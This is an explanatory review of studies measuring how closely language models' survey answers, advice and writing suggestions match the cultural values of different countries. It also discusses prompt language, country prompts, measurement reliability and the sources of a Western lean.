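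How closely models match Middle Eastern values depends on the test. In the study of moral values, the Middle East was one of the two regions where the models did worst. On the cultural map, GPT-4o came within 0.36 of Jordan when the prompt named the country, and Daryani and colleagues' four models made their smallest average error, 0.09, for Iran. The age of the models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was also tested in the study of moral values. The map's questions may be easier because social scientists have published countries' positions on it for decades, and a model may have learned them from that work.

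The results for East Asia are less clear. Taiwan was 2.40 from GPT-4o by default, almost exactly the average distance for all countries, but naming Taiwan in the prompt increased the distance to 3.94. Two years later, Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries and territories that the models in Daryani and colleagues' study estimated least accurately. Most of these places have official languages with plenty of text online, so the researchers doubt that a shortage of data alone explains the errors.

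## Do the answers change when the question names a country or comes in another language?

A developer who wants a model's answers to match opinion in Turkey could tell it to answer as a Turkish person would, or ask the questions in Turkish. Prompts that named a country usually helped in tests by Tao and colleagues, but studies by Durmus and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues reached different conclusions about whether translating the questions helps. Language matters more in ordinary use, because people always write to a chatbot in some language but seldom tell it their nationality.

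### Why language might carry opinions

*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) describes the intuition behind prompting a model in another language. The speakers of a language wrote most of the text in it, and that text contains their moral views, so a model that learned Turkish from such text should draw on those views when it answers in Turkish. If this were true, any model that became fluent in a language would also pick up its speakers' opinions without further work from developers.

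But a model can learn Turkish grammar from a translated American novel as well as from a Turkish newspaper. The people who publish online don't represent all of a language's speakers, and some societies have put much less of their writing online than others. Many languages are also spoken in several countries. Developers do much of the later training in English, so a model could learn a way of answering in English and use it in every other language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models may learn about other cultures largely through English, which would give them an outsider's view of Turkey even when they write in Turkish.

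### Ten models in eleven languages

*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested both kinds of prompt on ten models from American, European and Chinese companies. It used 39 questions from the World Values Survey and 24 from the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire that grew out of a study of one international company's employees. The questions were asked in 11 languages, each paired with one country, such as Turkish with Turkey and Arabic with Egypt.

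Most of the questions had official translations, and native speakers checked the rest. But even official translations can change a question. For example, one question in the English survey is about whether casual sex is justifiable, while the Arabic version is about sex outside marriage. Some differences in answers between languages may therefore come from the questions rather than the models.

The main comparison used three prompts. The first was in the local language and asked the model to reply "from the perspective of a human". The second was also in the local language but asked for the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person. The third was in English and also asked for the Turkish perspective. The researchers had also tried leaving out the perspective, but the models then switched between answering as people and answering as machines. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important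 and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any.

Changing the language moved the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but was less likely to move them in the right direction. For each question, the researchers correlated the models' answers for the 11 countries with those of the people who live there. On the World Values Survey, the average correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone and 0.44 with an English prompt that named the country. Naming the country in the local language gave 0.38, slightly lower than naming it in English. These averages cover the 23 questions on which answers varied enough for a meaningful correlation.

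Changing the language worked well on one of these questions, which asks how important religion is, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). With no country named, the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese, compared with 1.03 for people in Egypt and 3.25 for people in China. DeepSeek's model, however, rated religion as less important in Arabic than in Chinese.

The researchers also compared the models' answers to all 23 questions with each country's answers. With every kind of prompt, the models' answers were on average closest to those from Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan, whichever country the prompt was meant to match. The table gives the correlations for seven countries.

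| People in | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Turkey | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| China | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Germany | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Netherlands | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Asking in Hindi, Turkish, Arabic or Chinese brought the models' answers closer to opinion in the country in question than asking in English did. But the improvement was not specific to that country's language. The answers matched Turkish opinion better when the questions were in Arabic (0.33) than when they were in Turkish, and matched Chinese opinion better when the questions were in Hindi (0.42) than when they were in Chinese. Switching from English seems to have moved the models away from their usual answers without reliably moving them towards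 the opinions of people who speak the new language.

Country prompts had a similar weakness. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated more strongly with Americans' answers (0.72) than with Indians' (0.20). Only the request for an Arab perspective moved their answers well away from the four countries they usually matched. Even then, their answers matched people in Iran (0.67) better than people in Egypt (0.48).

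Japanese people answer these questions much as Germans, Americans and the Dutch do, so a model could come close to Japanese answers without any information about Japan. This may help explain why Japan is among the four closest countries.

### Variation is not agreement

A model's answers can vary from language to language without agreeing with local opinion in any of them. To show agreement, researchers need to compare the model's answers with what local people think and find that they are close. A high correlation across countries does not show this, because the model's answers can rise and fall with local opinion and still be far from it.

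The question about homosexuality in *LLMs and Cultural Values* illustrates the problem. People rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model figures below are averages across all ten models and the three kinds of prompt.

| Country | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 9.03 | 9.98 |
| United States | 6.50 | 9.93 |
| Russia | 2.60 | 8.21 |
| China | 2.32 | 8.39 |
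| Turkey | 2.08 | 7.87 |
| Iran | 1.60 | 7.75 |

Across the ten countries with survey data for this question, the models' average ratings and the survey respondents' average ratings have a correlation of 0.92. The models correctly gave higher ratings for the Netherlands than for Iran. But their rating for Iran was higher than the average American's and more than six points above the average Iranian's, so the correlation alone is a poor measure of how well the models adapted to Iran.

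### Danish, Dutch and Portuguese

Danish and Dutch make good test cases because each is spoken mainly in one country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, reasoned that if a model's values come from pre-training text, it should answer more like Danes when asked in Danish. If they come from later training, which is mostly in English, its Danish answers should look more American.

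Without naming a country, the researchers asked three GPT models and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down what each one said. Another model then labelled each reply as for or against. The researchers compared the share of imaginary people in favour with real shares from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. In Danish, three of the six leaned towards the United States, including the oldest GPT model and the smallest Gemma. None did in Portuguese, where the researchers compared the answers with opinion in both Portugal and Brazil. The results don't clearly support either explanation for where the values come from.

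Models that were better at a language did not reliably match local opinion better. Among the Gemma models, those with higher scores on language tests matched it more closely in all four languages. Among the GPT models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more capable models tended to match less well. How consistently a model answered when asked about the same topic again was a stronger predictor. All six models were less consistent than repeated samples of real survey respondents, and the best correlation with local opinion was only about 0.4. With so much noise, a small lean towards one of two similar countries is hard to measure.

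Denmark and the Netherlands are similar to the United States on many of these questions. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, answers to questions in Dutch correlated at 0.84 with Dutch opinion and 0.81 with American opinion. A small change in the questions or the models could reverse that order, so the American lean found in Dutch is weaker evidence than "five of the six" suggests.

### Why one study found that language helps

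Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about prompting in the local language. They tested eight models on 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, in eight languages and covering ten countries. Prompts in the local language gave a better match than English prompts in more than 82% of the 240 combinations of model, country and method.

The improvement was consistent but small. On a scale from 0 to 1, asking in Chinese rather than English raised the average similarity to Chinese opinion from 0.812 to 0.837. Asking in German raised the similarity to German opinion from 0.841 to 0.861. Naming the country in English gave almost exactly the same gains, and doing both raised similarity to 0.859 for China and 0.877 for Germany.

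These results conflict less with the weak ones than they first appear to. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model got closer to one country when the language changed. Read the same way, the correlations in *LLMs and Cultural Values* are better in the local language than in English for eight of the ten countries where English isn't the main language, and worse only for Germany and Russia. The low average of 0.23 comes from a harder test of whether the models differ from country to country in the way people do. Changing the language can bring a model closer to one country while doing little to reproduce the differences between countries.

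Liu and colleagues also used a different task, asking the models to write out percentages based on their "understanding of how humans may respond". If that request comes in Chinese, a model may reasonably give percentages for Chinese people, because the language hints at which country to describe, much as naming the country would. The same model may still give its usual advice when a Chinese speaker asks what to do about a divorce. But the imaginary surveys in the Danish and Dutch study offered a similar hint, so the task can't be the whole explanation.

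Translation quality probably isn't the reason either, since both large studies used the World Values Survey's own translations wherever they could. The age of the models doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because both include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of DeepSeek-V3.

GPT-5's results may matter for the future of language prompts because it was the newest model Liu and colleagues tested. Asking it in German rather than English slightly lowered its match with German opinion, from 0.883 to 0.880, while naming Germany in English raised the match to 0.913. Once the prompt named the country, switching to German or Chinese improved the score by less than 0.003. For this model, then, the two studies' results agree that the local language adds almost nothing to a country prompt.

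The method worked less well in Spanish. Liu and colleagues tested Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, three of the 12 Spanish-speaking countries in the survey. They suspect that asking in Spanish leads models to describe Spanish speakers in general.

### Distances between countries

Researchers who use language to stand for a country face a more basic problem, which is that some countries share a language. Vicario and colleagues asked one model, GPT-4o mini, how justifiable 13 things are, from tax evasion to euthanasia, in the languages used for the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They then combined the answers into a score for each country, weighting each language by its share of the country's interviews. Switzerland's score is about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian. All the interviews in Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia were in Arabic, so these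 countries get identical scores no matter what their people think.

The model's answers did vary between languages, though not along the lines of language families. The researchers wanted to know whether this variation preserved the differences between countries. If aᵢ and bᵢ are two countries' average ratings of item i, and both have data for n items, the distance between them is

d = √( (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

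The researchers calculated this distance for each pair of countries, once with the survey answers and once with the model's. The model's answers often understated the differences between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries. They also tended to slightly exaggerate the differences within each group, except between countries that share a language.

This happened mainly on personal matters such as homosexuality, abortion, divorce and casual sex. In every language, the model's answers clustered around those of WEIRD countries. The paper is inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere. It was probably more permissive, since people in WEIRD countries are more accepting in the surveys. The ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* were also far more accepting of homosexuality than people in Russia, China or Iran.

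Other topics followed different patterns. The model condemned bribery, tax evasion and fare dodging in nearly every language, more strictly than people do in most countries, including Western ones. People nearly everywhere say political violence is hardly ever justifiable, but the model's answers varied widely between languages and were generally more permissive. Opinion on political violence differs too little between countries to explain that variation. These findings come from 13 questions and a single small, older model, so the pattern for each topic may not hold for other questions or models.

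### Advice and everyday conversations

In surveys, a model must choose a number, but most people ask chatbots for advice. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions based on real requests to chatbots, on topics such as health, business and education. None mentioned a culture or a place. They asked five small or medium-sized models these questions in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese.

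They then translated all the replies into English and had another model sort them into six cultural contexts, such as Indian, Chinese or Western. That model matched most replies to the culture associated with the original language, so the language of a question changes the content of the advice as well as its wording. This fits Wang and Suresh's earlier finding that chatbots tend to assume China's rules when someone writes in Chinese. But a reply that is recognisably Indian because it mentions an Indian exam or festival can still recommend something most Indians would reject.

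The replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew also got lower scores from the model that graded them. To check whether the grader was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English replies into Hindi and some Hindi replies into English. The replies first written in English still scored higher. Someone who switches to Hindi for more locally relevant advice may therefore also get worse advice.

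A much larger study used real conversations. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in the 20 languages that people use most on its website. In each one, the user had asked for something without a single right answer. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values, such as honesty or encouragement, appeared in its replies. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and reduced them to four scales:

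- Deference or caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth or rigour: being positive and encouraging, or concentrating on accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: being open about uncertainty, or delivering a polished and confident result.

Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, most candid in Dutch and most focused on execution in Indonesian. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, so Claude's replies do not differ just because Hindi speakers, for example, ask for different things. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with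 different impressions of how good it is.

The four scales account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, and they mostly describe its manner, so a warm reply in Hindi could support an arranged marriage or advise against it. The study also has no data on what Hindi speakers value or how they want a chatbot to treat them. The extra warmth might follow the conventions of polite Hindi, or it might mean that Hindi speakers hear less about the flaws in their plans. Anthropic doesn't know which features of the training data cause the differences, or how much of the variation is desirable.

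### The risk of stereotypes

Naming a country gives a model more information than the language of the question does, and in most of these tests it brought the answers at least as close to local opinion as changing the language did. But the answers then depend on the model's picture of a typical person from that country, which can be a stereotype. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described its ideal job as organising bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields, with an occasional stop for craft beer. Meta's Llama, asked to answer as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade".

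The same thing can happen when the answer is only a number, though it is harder to spot. On the four-point question about religion, Germans average 2.73 and Indians 1.56, a gap of 1.17 points. When the models answered in English as a German and as an Indian, they averaged 3.28 and 1.27, a gap of 2.01. They portrayed Germans as less religious than they are and Indians as more religious. They did not exaggerate for every country, and rated religion as slightly less important for Turks and Iranians than Turks and Iranians do.

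Asking in another language is less likely to produce a caricature than naming a country, because it doesn't ask the model to play a role. But language is too vague to distinguish Chile from Argentina, and changing it may leave the model's opinions largely unchanged. Naming a country is more precise, but at best it produces the country's average opinion. If an Indian who isn't religious tells a chatbot where they live, they may get an answer suited to someone more devout than most Indians.

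## Can a model's survey answers be trusted, and do other tests agree?

Most of the evidence on the Western lean comes from asking models multiple-choice questions. When a person tells an interviewer that divorce is never justifiable, the answer usually reflects a fairly stable belief. A model might choose the same option because of the wording of the question, the order of the options or chance, and choose a different one when asked again. If this happens often, a model's place on the cultural map mostly reflects how the questionnaire was designed.

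Psychologists distinguish the reliability of a measurement from its validity. A reliable instrument gives about the same result each time, and a valid one measures what its users think it measures. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too much is reliable but not valid. Similarly, a model that rates homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time is answering reliably. To test the validity of that answer, researchers could check whether the model also gives accepting advice to a father in Cairo whose son has just come out.

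### Thirty ways to ask

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad tested the reliability of the cultural map by putting its ten questions to 12 models. Six were American (including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four were Chinese, one was French, and one, AceGPT-7B, was a Saudi-Chinese model trained for Arabic speakers.

Each question came with 30 introductions. The researchers described the respondent in ten ways, much as Tao and colleagues had, and wrote each description in a neutral tone, a friendly tone and what they called a combative tone. The friendly versions included phrases like "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative ones told the model to answer "directly and decisively". The researchers also repeated one neutral prompt ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance.

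They combined the results into a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over the ten repetitions, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over the 30 introductions. The "signal", σ_culture, is the standard deviation between the average answers of the different models. On national pride, for example, GPT-4o-mini had a σ_seed of 0.32 and a σ_prompt of 0.51. With a σ_culture of 0.70, the ratio is about 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own variation is larger than the typical difference between models.

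The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%), and above 2 for 14 of them. Larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o went over the limit on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality changed in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt.

Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues, though it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Question wording also mattered. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often refused to say how important God was in its life. That small change made the question the least reliable of the ten. When they restored the survey's wording, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

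Two models had no position because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 versions, and AceGPT refused every time to say how proud it was of its nationality. AceGPT would have been the most interesting model to place, since its developers trained it for Arabic speakers. Such refusals aren't random, because developers often train models to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects, and countries also differ most on these subjects.

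### What the ratio can and can't undermine

A high ratio can mean that a model's answers vary a lot or that the models agree with each other. Yi-6B, a Chinese model, rated homosexuality and abortion on the same ten-point scale, and its answers varied more on homosexuality. Yet its ratio was lower for homosexuality (1.62) than for abortion (1.95), because the 12 models disagreed more about homosexuality.

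The ratio compares models with each other, so it can't show whether they are all far from public opinion in a particular country. Suppose every model rated homosexuality between 9 and 10, and each model's rating varied by half a point from one prompt to the next. The models would hardly differ, so the ratio would be above 1 for all of them. But every rating would be far from the average in Turkey (2.08) or Iran (1.60).

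The ratio is therefore a good reason not to rank models. On the axis from survival to self-expression, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28 and GPT-4o scored 3.66. A change of tone shifted Mistral-7B's score by slightly more than that gap of 2.38, so it would be rash to call either model more Western.

The shared lean toward self-expression holds up better. All ten models that could be placed on the map were in its self-expression half, and the friendly and combative tones on average moved them further in that direction. Scores on the traditional-secular axis varied widely, from −1.72 (fairly traditional) to 3.96 (very secular).

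Nguyen and Ahmad also make the problem look a little worse by adding the standard deviations from chance and wording, which gives an upper limit on the noise. If chance and wording affect the answers independently, the usual method is to square the two standard deviations, add them and take the square root. This lowers the ratio for GPT-4o-mini on national pride from about 1.2 to 0.86, and some of the 49 pairs would pass under this method.

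They draw a stronger conclusion, that the lean may reflect the questionnaire more than the models' training. They asked only ten questions, all in English, so they can't rule this out with their own data. But Atari and colleagues found a similar lean with 262 survey variables, and Durmus and colleagues found one with mostly political questions from Pew. If the questionnaires were responsible, each would have to mislead in the same direction.

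### Changing the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the option's text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 was the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Researchers who use only one format could easily mistake an effect of that format for a cultural difference.

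Testing a model's behaviour instead of its stated opinions does not by itself make the results reliable either. In one such test, the researchers had a model rewrite job application letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, then asked each of the five models which applicant it preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating made a large difference when the letters contrasted long-term and short-term thinking, but almost none when they contrasted attitudes to hierarchy.

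Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few topics are enough to judge a model's values. They used psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They had models answer a survey as if they were people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by how similar the answers were. In both the models' answers and the real survey data, groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the groups based on all six hardly better than chance. So neither a country's nor a model's views on authority can be reliably inferred from its views on family.

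In their last test, the researchers asked the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries and compared the results with the countries' real answers. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that software put together using real answers to half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. The researchers conclude that people in one country are a better guide to opinion in another than a model is.

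This comparison is harsher than it looks because, as on the cultural map, it sets a model's single answers against national averages, which tend to lie close together near the middle of each scale. Most individuals, including citizens of the country in question, would also be further from these averages than the averages are from each other.

A model can also look good by giving middling answers for every country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of nearly all of Hofstede's dimensions, while the countries themselves were much more spread out. A country whose people hold middling views will then seem well represented. The study therefore judges a portrayal partly by how far it departs from the global average.

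Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference, as Khan and colleagues showed by repeating an experiment on how GPT-4o values human lives. When the model had to choose between saving people from one country and people from another, it favoured some of the 11 countries over others. Once the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. Both results are valid, because a model may lean slightly towards one answer when forced to choose and still never express that preference in normal use. Many survey tests of the Western lean force a choice, so they may exaggerate views that a user would seldom see.

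The researchers write that survey results may still hold in particular circumstances. They recommend that people who run these tests publish their methods in advance, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking result.

### One answer or a hundred

Results also depend on how the software chooses each word of a model's answer. It can always take the most probable next word, or it can pick one at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, as chatbots usually do. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared the two methods on four small models, using 143 questions based on the World Values Survey.

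The measure was the mean squared difference between a model's answers and a country's average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. A Mistral model that reasoned step by step differed from Americans by 0.022 when it drew words at random and by 0.188 when it always took the most probable word. This one setting determines whether the model looks quite American or much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians.

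A stable result took about 100 repetitions, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten. Libovický found that taking the most probable word as the answer usually made models look less like people. Tao and colleagues used this method, so the distances they measured may be too large, but the direction of the lean could still be right.

A model can match a country's average survey answers even when its simulated respondents are much more predictable than real people. Among people, related opinions, such as those on religion and abortion, are only loosely linked. Libovický treated each run of a model as one respondent and found that, in most setups, the answers were more tightly linked than people's are. This was true of the Mistral setup that came closest to the American averages, and its pattern of links differed from the American one more than Iran's does.

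### Advice on personal problems

The best check on validity would be to test whether models also lean Western when people ask them for help, as Jeripity Venkata's audit tried to do. It collected 840 pieces of advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas, such as whether to leave an unhappy marriage or report a relative's wrongdoing. Some prompts were in English and others in the local language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India".

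Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the audit subtracted each country's benchmark, taken from the World Values Survey, from these ratings. The advice was more individualist than the benchmark by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 points for Nigeria, but it was 0.43 points more collectivist for Japan.

The benchmarks have a serious flaw. The audit identifies each survey question by number, but four of the five numbers belong to questions on other subjects in the official World Values Survey questionnaire.

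| Question number | Dilemmas that use it | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 3 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
| 75 | 1 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| 45 | 2 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| 31 | 2 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
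| 6 | 2 | Religion | Importance of religion |

The mistake seems to go beyond the labels. On the supposed divorce question, India scores 2.39, Germany 2.35 and the United States 2.10, which would mean that Indians are more accepting of divorce than Germans or Americans. The audit therefore seems to have compared advice about an arranged marriage with people's views on respect for authority. Eight of the ten dilemmas have this problem.

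The scaling is also doubtful. Several countries have a benchmark of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which a national average could reach only if everyone gave the same extreme answer. The calculation probably stretched the scores so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5. A benchmark of 5.00 for Japan would then mean only that Japan ranked highest, and subtracting it from a rating of advice would make little sense.

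Most of the difference between countries comes from these benchmarks. The advice had similar average ratings for Nigeria (3.91) and Japan (3.68), but the average benchmark was about 2.05 for Nigeria and 4.11 for Japan. The large gap for Nigeria and the reversal for Japan are therefore poor evidence about how the advice compares with local values. The audit attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes, which is possible, but its data can't show it.

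The ratings themselves are more useful. The average was above 3 for all ten countries, and the rating instructions called 3 balanced. It was highest for the United States (4.23) and Germany (4.22), and lowest for India (3.04). In English, the advice was rated around 4.2 when users gave no country and about 3.8 when they said they were from Nigeria. So the models' usual advice was fairly individualist, and they adjusted it somewhat when they knew the user's country.

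Even this result needs caution, because the two models that did the rating agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575) and their instructions named the user's country. Many of the dilemmas also make clear what the user wants. One user hates the degree their parents chose, another doesn't want to give up her career, and a third feels they need a therapist but is under family pressure not to see one. A model that simply supports the user will score as individualist. Many Nigerians might give the same advice, but the audit didn't collect answers from any.

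### Completing Arabic sentences

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tested what models write about everyday life in Arabic. They collected 628 posts from Twitter and removed one word or phrase from each, such as a dish, a drink or a person's name. In 250 posts the context was clearly Arab. In one, for example, the writer mentioned their Arab cooking and then named the dish they had made that day. The other 378 did not point to any particular culture.

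The researchers also listed 20,368 Arab and Western names and things that could fill the gaps. For each post, they paired every Arab item with every Western one and recorded how often a model found the Western item more probable:

score = (1 / (N × M)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ) > P(aᵢ)]

N is the number of Arab items (a), and M is the number of Western items (b). The expression in square brackets equals 1 when the Western item is more probable and 0 otherwise. Two Arab and two Western dishes make four pairs, so if the Western dish is more probable in two of them, the score is 50%.

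A model that interpreted the posts with a clearly Arab context correctly should score close to 0% on them. The 16 models mostly scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as on the neutral posts. Models trained only on Arabic text also had high scores, though most of the multilingual models scored even higher. Showing the models a few Arab examples first usually lowered the scores.

The models hardly used the context. Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western things, but 50% means no preference. Ignoring the context is still a striking failure when the sentence mentions Islamic prayer and the model suggests an alcoholic drink. Word frequency may also have contributed, because a common Western name can be more probable than a rare Arab one in almost any sentence.

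The test covers cultural knowledge and associations. A model that fills the gap with the right dessert could still express views on divorce that are far from those of most Arabs. Most of the models tested are now old, and GPT-4 is among the newest. Still, the result avoids the weaknesses of survey answers, because nobody asked the models for an opinion or told them to act as an average human being.

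### Suggestions while people write

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, measured the effect of AI suggestions on people's writing. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some of them, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, a few words at a time, which they could accept or ignore.

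The instructions to GPT-4o mentioned no country. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food, and Christmas for a festival. Sushi isn't Western, but it is a typical choice for Americans eating out. When the text already contained something Indian, GPT-4o adapted its suggestions. Indian writers accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, but the Indian writers edited them in slightly more of their tasks.

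Indian and American essays were more similar in meaning when written with suggestions, with a similarity score of 0.54, up from 0.48 without them. The researchers also trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for texts written with suggestions. For the emails, which contain few obvious clues like the name of a festival, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

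Some of this is because suggestions make everyone's writing more uniform, as essays also became more similar among Indians and among Americans. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and then the reverse. Indians moved towards the Americans' usual style more than Americans moved towards the Indians' (0.22 compared with 0.12 standard deviations), though both effects were small. Better grammar doesn't explain the result, since a grammar checker found similar reductions in errors for both groups.

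In the essays about Diwali, one person writing without help described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "joyous celebrations", which could describe a festival almost anywhere. It was accurate but would teach an outsider less.

The experiment gives weaker evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the 24 without. The share who wrote about Christmas was 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without. These numbers are too small to show much, as the researchers acknowledge. Their similarity figures are also less certain than they look, because the statistical test treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent when they came from just over a hundred people. But the researchers assigned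 the suggestions at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the suggestions caused the change in style, at least in this group of mostly well-educated Indians who work online.

### Where the two kinds of test agree

Both kinds of test support the claim that models have a Western default when the prompt doesn't suggest another culture. In surveys, the default appears with different sets of questions and in models from several countries. In the writing experiment, it appeared in the first few words GPT-4o offered. The two methods have different weaknesses, so the default is unlikely to be only a side effect of multiple-choice questions.

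The surveys and the other tests also show that models adapt to context unevenly. Country prompts bring models' survey answers closer to people's answers for most countries, but move them further away for others. GPT-4o's suggestions changed once an Indian writer had mentioned something Indian, while the models in the Arabic test mostly failed to adapt to much stronger hints.

More precise claims depend on how the model is tested. Changing the tone, format or sampling can change which country a model is closest to, how far it is from that country, and which of two models leans further West. If a study doesn't vary these, its result may hold only for the setup it tested.

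Tests other than surveys also provide little evidence about models' moral views. Examples such as pizza and Christmas are evidence of what a model treats as normal, but not of how it would advise someone about duty when they must choose between a career and an ageing parent. The only study of such advice used faulty benchmarks. The evidence that models lean Western on family, religion and sexuality therefore still comes mainly from surveys. Researchers could test this properly by giving the same dilemmas to models and to people in Lagos and Osaka, then comparing their advice.

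## Where does the Western lean come from?

To find the cause of the lean, researchers would ideally train the same model several times, changing only one thing each time, such as the training text or the preference data. That is too expensive for large models, so they mostly compare released models, which differ in many ways at once.

If the training text causes the Western lean, base models should already lean Western, and models trained on less English should lean less. If fine-tuning causes it, the lean should appear or grow between the base model and the finished assistant. If it comes from the developer's own society, models from Chinese developers should answer more like Chinese people.

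### English in the training text

In August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Spanish came next with 6.0%. But websites vary widely in size, so these shares are only a rough guide to what models learn from.

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a better guide because developers have trained many language models on filtered versions of it. Software identifies the main language of each page. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gives the language shares for an October 2025 crawl and estimates of how many people speak each language.

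| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
| Russian | 253 | 6.1% |
| German | 134 | 6.0% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% |
| Arabic | 335 | 0.65% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| Swahili | 87 | 0.010% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

German has about 31 times as many pages as Hindi but less than a quarter as many speakers. Developers filter this text and add other sources, so a particular model's training data can have quite different shares of each language.

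The amount of text in each language could explain part of the Western lean, but not all of it. Russian has the second-most pages in the table, after English. Yet in the tests of ten models described earlier, the models' answers for Russia were far more accepting of homosexuality than Russians' own answers. English text also isn't all Western, since many Nigerians and Indians write in English.

Models trained for other languages are a more direct test. In the Arabic sentence-completion study by Naous and colleagues, even models trained only on Arabic text often ignored the Arab context, though most of the multilingual models did worse, so the mix of languages probably matters. But Arabic web pages also cover Western films, food and celebrities, so training data without any English text still includes Western content.

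### Before and after fine-tuning

If the lean came entirely from the training text, fine-tuning shouldn't change it much. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested this on nine open models in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. Two were base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the other seven were fine-tuned versions of them. Of those seven, three were fine-tuned only on example replies, and four were finished chat models that also had preference training.

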